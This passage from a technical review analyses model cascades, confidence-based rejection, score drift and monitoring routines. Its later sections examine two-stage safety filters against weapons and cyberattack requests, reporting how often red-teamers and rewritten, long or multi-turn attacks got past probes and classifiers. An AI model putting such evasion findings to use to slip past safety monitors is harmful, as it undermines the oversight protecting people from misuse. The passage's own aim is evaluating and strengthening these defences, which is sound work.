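Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal is the main limit on cascade performance. The Claude and GPT cascades showed no statistically detectable loss compared with their large models, but the Gemini cascade, which had the weakest signal, showed a detectable loss.

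The results support this less well than they seem to. The Gemini cascade closed about 61% of the gap between its small and large models, and the Claude cascade, with the strongest signal, only about 53%. The Claude cascade came closer to its large model mainly because its small model was already close. The gap was 0.036, so closing less than half of it was enough to get within 0.02. The Gemini pair had a gap of 0.070 and would have had to close 71% of it. (The Claude cascade might have closed more of its gap at a higher threshold, but the selection rule picked the cheapest one that qualified.)

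Failing to detect a loss also doesn't prove there is none. The interval for the Claude cascade allows a loss of up to 0.039, which is more than the gap between Haiku and Opus. It also includes the loss of 0.026 observed for Gemini. To show that a cascade is about as good as its large model, an evaluator would have to set a maximum acceptable loss in advance and find that the whole interval lies within it. With a limit of 0.02, the Claude cascade would fail this test and the GPT cascade would be borderline.

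The decisions that the small models deferred were hard for the large models too. Switching to the large model raised kappa on those decisions from 0.211 to 0.471 for Claude, from 0.502 to 0.669 for GPT and from 0.250 to 0.513 for Gemini, but these kappas were still far below the large models' overall values. Some of the deferred decisions may have had no clear answer, which would limit how much a larger model could help. Haiku's average confidence was 0.909 when the experts agreed and 0.833 when one of them disagreed.

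The savings follow from the cost formula. Haiku cost $1.64 per 1,000 decisions and Opus cost $9.49, so a cascade that deferred 7% of decisions to Opus cost about $2.27. The GPT cascade cost about $3.54 and reached a kappa of 0.763. Haiku alone reached 0.783 for less than half the price of the GPT cascade, so an operator should compare a cascade with every affordable model used alone, not just with the cascade's own large model.

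Median response times also don't show the longer wait for deferred decisions, which go through both models. The slowest 5% of decisions took at least 10.5 seconds in the GPT cascade, only slightly less than the 11.2 seconds with GPT-5.4 alone.

The small models in this study were right on 88% to 92% of decisions, so the cascades could keep most of the small models' answers. The study therefore provides little evidence about models with 40% accuracy. Even a system that always judged the criterion unmet would have been right on 75% of these decisions.

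### Comparing the confidence of two models

The optimal rule subtracts one model's chance of being right from another's, so an operator who uses the models' confidences in place of those chances needs both on the same scale. In the running example, the small model's raw scores are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. If the uneven large model is calibrated, its confidences are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30.

| Questions | Large minus small, raw scores | Large minus small, both calibrated |
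|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Medium | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Hard | −0.60 | 0.10 |

With the raw scores, the large model never seems better, so the system would never defer. If the operator forced it to defer some questions, it would start with the easy ones, where the large model helps least. After recalibrating the small model, the system would defer the medium-difficulty questions first. Recalibrating with an increasing function doesn't change how the small model's scores rank the questions, but it can change how the questions rank by the difference between the two models' scores.

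Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, use calibrated differences without running the large model on every input:

1. Recalibrate both models on labelled validation data.
2. Sort the validation inputs by the small model's confidence and divide them into groups of equal size.
3. In each group, subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's.
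4. Keep the small model's answers in the groups where this difference is smallest, and defer the rest. The number of groups to keep depends on the budget.

In use, the system needs only the small model's confidence to assign an input to a group. Unlike a single threshold, this method can defer a group with middling confidence without deferring one with lower confidence. With the uneven large model, it would defer the medium questions first.

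Hao and colleagues tested the method on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Recalibration reduced the small model's expected calibration error (ECE) on new MMLU questions from 0.183 to 0.090. On five sets of questions and programming tasks, calibrated differences balanced accuracy and deferral better than raw differences at every setting. On ImageNet, the two performed almost equally because the small image classifier was already well calibrated.

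The choice of calibration method hardly mattered. Averaged over all deferral rates, the cascade closed 0.70 of the accuracy gap on MMLU whether it used histogram binning, temperature scaling or Platt scaling, compared with 0.5 for random deferral. On grade-school maths problems, it closed between 0.75 and 0.76.

A simpler method could use the same calibration labels to count how often each model is right in each group, then defer in the groups where the large model's lead is greatest. This needs no confidence scores from the large model. Like the separate corrections for each subject, these counts can be noisy when each group has few labels. Averages of calibrated confidence may be steadier because the calibration function uses all the labels together.

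### Different thresholds for different outputs

A small model's score can mean different things for different kinds of answer, as it did for the history and chemistry questions. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues, 2026) studies this at Amazon, where language models fill in product details such as colour or weight. The model either gives a value or reports that no valid value applies. The second answer can be correct, so it differs from rejection.

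The small model was a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on about 9 million examples, and the large one was Qwen3-235B-A22B. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On about 408,000 test examples, it detected errors with an AUROC of 0.743 among answers that gave a value and 0.715 among "no value" answers. Among values, the AUROC was 0.86 for numbers but 0.72 for free text. A single threshold also deferred some kinds of product detail much more often than others, with one setting deferring 14.5% of yes-or-no values and 48.3% of free-text ones.

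| System | Values: precision | Values: recall | "No value": precision | "No value": recall | Deferred | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 79.1% | 90.2% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Large model alone | 75.5% | 67.7% | 38.8% | 57.6% | 100% | 19.8 |
| One threshold for all answers | 81.2% | 84.8% | 59.8% | 47.5% | 28.4% | 6.3 |
| One threshold for values only | 81.7% | 84.7% | 60.1% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 6.0 |
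| A threshold for each kind of value | 81.5% | 86.2% | 64.5% | 46.9% | 19.3% | 4.6 |

(Precision is the share of a system's answers of that type that are right, and recall is the share of the cases needing that type of answer that it gets right.)

Mansoori and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each kind of value and never deferring "no value" answers. The optimal rule supports keeping the small model's "no value" answers, since 88.3% of them were right, compared with only 38.8% of the large model's. This is a stronger reason than the small difference in AUROC. The benefit of separate thresholds is less clear. They cut the cost from 6.0 to 4.6, but the researchers had also aimed for a lower deferral rate, and they don't report results for a single threshold at that rate.

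The cascade looks less favourable on overall accuracy. The precision and recall figures imply that the small model alone was right on 79.7% of all examples, the recommended cascade on 79.3% and the large model on 65.9%. Compared with the small model alone, the cascade reduced wrong values from about 196 to 162 per 1,000 examples but increased wrong "no value" answers from about 7 to 45. It would cost the operator 4.6 times as much and make slightly more errors in total. The cascade could still make sense for a shop where a wrong weight does more harm than a missing one.

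### Deferring some inputs and rejecting others

If neither model is likely to answer correctly, the system can reject the input instead of paying for a second wrong answer. Let a rejection cost 0.3 and a call to the large model 0.12, with an error still costing 1. With the uneven large model, the expected costs per question are:

| Questions | Keep | Defer | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 0.27 − 0.10 = 0.17 | 0.30 |
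| Medium | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.30 |

Deferring a medium question costs 0.15 for the expected error plus 0.12 for the call. Deferring an easy question costs 0.10 less, because the large model is 10 percentage points more accurate on easy questions than on medium ones. The lowest-cost policy is to answer easy questions with the small model, defer medium ones and reject hard ones, for a total cost of 251. The lowest total is 260 without deferral and 501 without rejection.

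Zellinger and Thomson built cascades in which each model except the last has two thresholds. A model answers if its estimated chance of being right is above the higher threshold, rejects the question for the whole system if the estimate is below the lower, and defers to the next model if it is in between. The last model can only answer or reject.

On MMLU, a cascade of the three Llama3 models matched the 405B model at an average cost of under $3.00 per million tokens, compared with $5.00 for the 405B model alone. Zellinger and Thomson also report that rejecting 20% of questions cut the 405B model's error rate by 30%. Their error rate is the generalized risk used in AUGRC, so rejecting 20% of questions at random would already cut it by 20%. The error rate among answered questions therefore falls by only 12.5%.

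A small model can reject questions itself, or rejection can wait until the large model has seen them. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) compared these approaches in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, using a loss that combined errors, running costs and rejections, with a range of weights for each. Across six benchmarks, early rejection by the small model lowered this loss by 2.2% on average. Costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while rejections rose by 4.1%.

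The results varied a good deal between pairs of models. Early rejection lowered the loss by 24% when Llama 1B passed questions to Llama 405B on a summarisation task, but raised it by 12% when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model passed maths problems to a 72-billion-parameter one. Zellinger and colleagues tuned the thresholds on only about 300 examples, so some of this variation may be noise.

Early rejection is more useful when the same questions are hard for both models, which also makes deferral less useful. If the small model's low confidence predicts that the large model will fail too, the system can reject the question without calling the large model. The even large model is right on 95% of the hard questions, so deferring one would cost only 0.17. Rejecting all 500 at the first stage would lose 475 correct answers.

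## When the scores stop working in use

An operator sets a threshold using labelled answers to past inputs, but later inputs may be different. Certificates no longer hold once the data change, and in the image cascades that Jitkrittum and colleagues tested, a shift in class frequencies alone was enough to make confidence-based deferral unreliable. Setting a new threshold fixes a deployed system if the scores have moved up or down but kept their order, but no threshold helps if the scores no longer rank predictions correctly.

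Suppose that the operator of the worked example uses a threshold of 0.99, which keeps the 200 easy questions with a 10% error rate. Then a software update changes the scores, with one of these two results:

| Score after the update | Answers | Wrong if the order is intact | Wrong if the order is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 0.96 | 500 | 400 | 400 |

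In both cases the system now keeps 500 answers, and 200 of them (40%) are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.995 brings the error rate back to 10% if the order is intact, but leaves it at 40% if the order is broken. This problem is hard to detect from the AUROC, which falls only from 0.77 to 0.71 because the rejected answers are still wrong more often than the kept ones.

Even if the scores still rank the model's answers correctly, changing the threshold may not restore accuracy. For example, if the model now gets only 140 of the 200 easy questions right, its answers to those 200 may still be its most accurate as a group, but no threshold will give 90% accuracy.

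### Which answers to label

An operator can tell the two cases in the table apart by labelling a random sample of 100 kept answers. About 40 of them will have a score of 0.995 and about 60 a score of 0.99. If the order is intact, the operator should find about 4 errors among the 40 and 36 among the 60. If it is broken, the operator should find about 16 and 24. The total is 40 either way, so the operator has to compare the error rates at the two scores. With this few labels, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of up to about 10 percentage points, so the 50-point difference expected when the order is intact is easy to see, but a difference of 10 points would be hard to detect.

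Labels for deferred inputs often take no extra work, because a person answers those inputs anyway. But they can't reveal errors the model makes with high confidence, because those inputs aren't deferred. Suppose the model starts getting half of the easy questions wrong while still giving them a score of 0.99. The error rate among kept answers rises from 10% to 50%, but the 800 deferred questions look the same as before.

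When confidence scores fall, the system keeps fewer answers, though these may be as accurate as before. The deferred inputs are then worth labelling, because only their labels can show whether a lower threshold would be safe.

### A threshold moved from science questions to TruthfulQA

Shen tested what happens when an operator reuses a threshold on a different task. For five models, the study set thresholds on the science questions with a 20% error limit and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five broke the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Shen then recalibrated the scores for each task by temperature scaling and tried again:

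| Model | Errors with every answer kept | Old threshold: kept | Old threshold: errors | Recalibrated: kept | Recalibrated: errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.5% | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% | 0.581 |
| Gemma3-12B | 32.9% | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% | 0.640 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.3% | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% | 0.519 |
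| Gemma3-4B | 58.8% | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – | 0.527 |

Four of the five thresholds kept nearly every answer, so the error rates were close to those with no threshold. Three of these models had met the limit on the science questions without rejecting anything. Their thresholds reflected how easy those questions were, and the questions they were later applied to were not as easy.

Recalibration brought Gemma3-12B to within a point of the limit because its scores ranked its TruthfulQA answers fairly well. It did not help Llama3.1-8B, whose scores ranked the answers almost at random. The bound derived earlier from AUROC implies that no threshold could keep more than about 3% of that model's answers at a 20% error rate, provided that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The ranking was already poor on the science questions, where the AUROC was only 0.538.

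The operator should look for a new threshold even when recalibration fails, as Qwen2.5-14B shows. With the old threshold, the model kept every answer, whether or not its scores were recalibrated. But the threshold that Shen certified for it on labelled TruthfulQA questions met the limit.

### What changed inputs do to the order

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on four sets of satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder and added simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise to the test images. E-AURC measures how well confidence scores rank correct predictions above wrong ones, and lower is better. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. The classifiers were also overconfident on the degraded images, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not correct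 this.

Under heavy cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, which makes some of these results hard to interpret. Rejecting the least confident 10% of images no longer improved accuracy on average, but at 15% accuracy even a perfect ranking could add only 1.7 points. A useless score would have an E-AURC of roughly 0.285 at that accuracy, so the scores may still have carried some information on average. The evidence that the scores ranked images badly is stronger for the most overconfident encoders, where rejecting the least confident images lowered accuracy.

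*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports the same trend on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It also includes a test of cancer detection on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the images differed more from the training data, the accuracy of the kept answers fell further below what it would have been if the scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

Other shifts do less damage to the ranking of answers by confidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini with a third as many video frames. Rejecting the least confident answers still reduced errors steadily, but the confidence scores hardly changed. A threshold chosen with the original number of frames would therefore keep almost as many answers as before, even though the model had much less video to work from.

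*ShadowTransfer* (2026) found that models marking shadows in overhead images of an unfamiliar city could still match their usual quality at some threshold. Most of the deterioration was in pixels that really were shadow. However, the study ranked those pixels by their predicted probability of being shadow. With the usual cutoff of one half, the model is right about a true shadow pixel exactly when that probability is above one half, so every right answer automatically ranks above every wrong one. The result for shadow pixels therefore shows that the models missed more shadow, but it can't show whether the order changed.

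Some inputs have no right answer among the options. A model that sends requests to one of ten departments will be wrong about every request meant for an eleventh. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) argues that a rejection rule has to handle these inputs together with ordinary errors and errors on altered inputs. Detecting unusual inputs is not enough, because a model can classify some of them correctly and still make mistakes on familiar ones. In the paper's experiments, margins between raw logits were more reliable than scores computed after softmax.

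### Watching the scores without labels

A monitor can detect shifts in a classifier's scores without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested such a monitor on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed earlier set and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. It detected 86.8% of the shifts, with an average delay of about 40 prompts for the 100-score window. On realistic mixed traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong reset the alarm level using representative traffic.

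Leong created most of the shifts by switching from harmless prompts to harmful ones, so the detection rate is for changes in the scores, not losses of accuracy. In the table at the start of this section, the scores are the same whether the order is intact or broken, so a monitor based on these scores would give the same alarm for both.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated an update to a language model whose internal representations feed a toxic-comment classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They report that 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, though their other figures imply about 80%. A monitor could easily detect a 0.12 fall in average confidence over a few hundred comments, but nobody could tell from that fall alone that the classifier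 had become useless.

The simulated update was probably much harsher than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They say the smallest damaging change turns each representation by about 1 degree, but by their own formula, random noise of that size in 896 dimensions would turn it by about 31 degrees. The experiment therefore can't show how often real updates cause such a collapse, but it supports their advice to check labelled examples after every update.

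Rabanser and Papernot suggest reweighting old labelled data to resemble the new inputs, which would save some labelling. Leong found that this can fail without warning. For three of the four classifiers, the method separated old prompts from new ones perfectly and gave every old prompt the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect.

### Groups for which rejection works less well

A threshold that works on average can fail for a particular group. Jones and colleagues studied this on five datasets, including the celebrity photographs described earlier. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On three other datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

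One of those datasets contains chest X-rays, which the model checks for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, and a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these are the patients who may still need treatment.

When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate in every group, rejection improved accuracy for all the groups. The training needs group labels, but the finished model does not. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if a model is less certain about under-represented groups, rejection leaves people in those groups without a prediction more often.

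Results can also vary by language. In *MKA*, Duwal (2025) had models compare their answers across languages before deciding whether to abstain. Accuracy improved by 71.2% for Bengali and 15.5% for English over a baseline without this check, and the gains also depended on the model.

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, classified medical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. Their system keeps a prediction only if its confidence is high enough, the symptoms in the note support it, and a separate check finds no problem with the language. On 5,000 notes, it kept 72.3% of predictions, and 84.4% of those were correct, compared with 71.5% of all predictions. About 62% of the deferred predictions were wrong, so the checks were fairly good at picking out errors.

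Those figures combine the three languages. The overall accuracy would also be 84.4% if the system were right on only half of the kept notes in one language, which made up a tenth of the total, and on 88.2% of the rest. An operator can find such a language only by labelling enough kept answers in each one.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Ranking quality on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well the scores work on inputs that someone has chosen to cause errors. In the original worked example, with a threshold of 0.99, the system accepts wrong answers to 20 of 1,000 questions. An ordinary user asks one of these questions 2% of the time, but an attacker who finds just one can submit it repeatedly.

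Random checks are unlikely to catch a rare attack. If one kept answer in 10,000 comes from an attack, a random sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including it. Overall accuracy can also look normal during an attack. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that an attacker can make an image classifier more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones without changing its accuracy.

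A second classifier can help detect an attack aimed only at the first. Leong compared the scores of two safety classifiers on 49 harmful prompts altered to get past one of them. Large differences between the scores exposed 37 of the 49 prompts with one second classifier and 46 with the best one. An attacker who knew about the check and had full access to both models got past both on 11 of 20 prompts. The check also doesn't help when both classifiers already give the same verdict.

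### Two-stage safety filters

Some AI developers run cascades of this kind against deliberate misuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a filter that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. A probe on Claude's internal values scores every exchange while Claude writes its reply.
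2. If the score is above a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The filter combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and decides whether to refuse.

For a month, Anthropic ran the filter in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full filter would have refused 0.05% of queries. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, there would have been about 110 times as many refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives this as a main advantage of the design, since the probe can raise many false alarms without troubling users.

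The low computation follows from the cascade formula. In an earlier version, the first stage used a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computation needed to run the second stage on everything. The probe uses almost no computation, so the new total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

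Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the filter and found one serious weakness. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of filters. The new rate is less than a third of the old one, but the difference could be luck, because at the old rate testers would have found one or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the questions and rewards in the meantime. No tester found one method that worked on all eight target questions, though experts outside the paid programme did find such methods for the earlier two-stage version.

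The refusal rate doesn't measure what the filter misses. The larger classifier doesn't check the roughly 94.5% of traffic that the probe passes, so a harmful exchange with a low probe score gets through. The average also doesn't show that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier did.

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides cases that score above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and the language model decides the rest. Sending 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

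They set the probes' thresholds on short prompts and then tested several other kinds:

| | Attention probe | MultiMax probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 35.9% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection missed | 43.4% | 38.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
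| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 82.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

On long prompts, the attention probe missed most attacks and raised no false alarms, while this version of the MultiMax probe did the opposite. This could happen if the scores of all long prompts shifted down for the first probe and up for the second. A separate threshold for long prompts might then correct many of the errors, but error rates at a single threshold can't show whether attacks still tended to score higher than harmless prompts. The selected probe, which combines scores across the prompt differently, avoided the problem without training on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues say that none of their techniques significantly reduces the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

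### A monitoring routine

For every input, the operator should log the answer, the unrounded score, whether the system kept the answer, and the model and prompt versions. The log should also include any group the input belongs to that matters, such as language, subject or input length, and the larger model's answer if there is one.

The system should record missing scores separately and defer those inputs. Shen could recover a confidence score from only 71.6% of Llama3.2-1B's responses. Leong found that three reasoning models used as safety monitors each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens. Replacing the empty replies with a default score would have hidden the failure.

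How often to label answers depends on how much damage is acceptable between checks. If a system keeps 200 answers a day and their error rate jumps from 10% to 50%, up to 560 extra errors can build up between weekly checks. Any change to the model, prompt or software also requires a check before the new version goes live.

For a 10% error limit, an operator could label 100 randomly chosen kept answers each week and act if 16 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, this happens in about 4% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 20%, the check has an 87% chance of catching it in the first week. The chance of catching a rise to 15% is only 43% each week, so the operator should also look at the total over several weeks. Small groups need extra labels of their own.

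The action depends on where the errors are:

| What the operator finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Too many errors, mostly just above the threshold | Set a higher threshold |
| Too many errors, as common at the highest scores as at lower ones | Stop keeping answers and look for another score |
| Too many errors in one group | Set a separate threshold for that group, or defer all of it |
| A change in coverage or in the distribution of scores | Label answers on both sides of the threshold immediately |
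| Evidence of a deliberate attack | Defer similar inputs and test the system against variants |

A new threshold needs its own check on newly labelled answers. Until those labels are available, the system should defer everything that the new threshold would keep. If no threshold passes this check, the operator should stop using the small model for that task.
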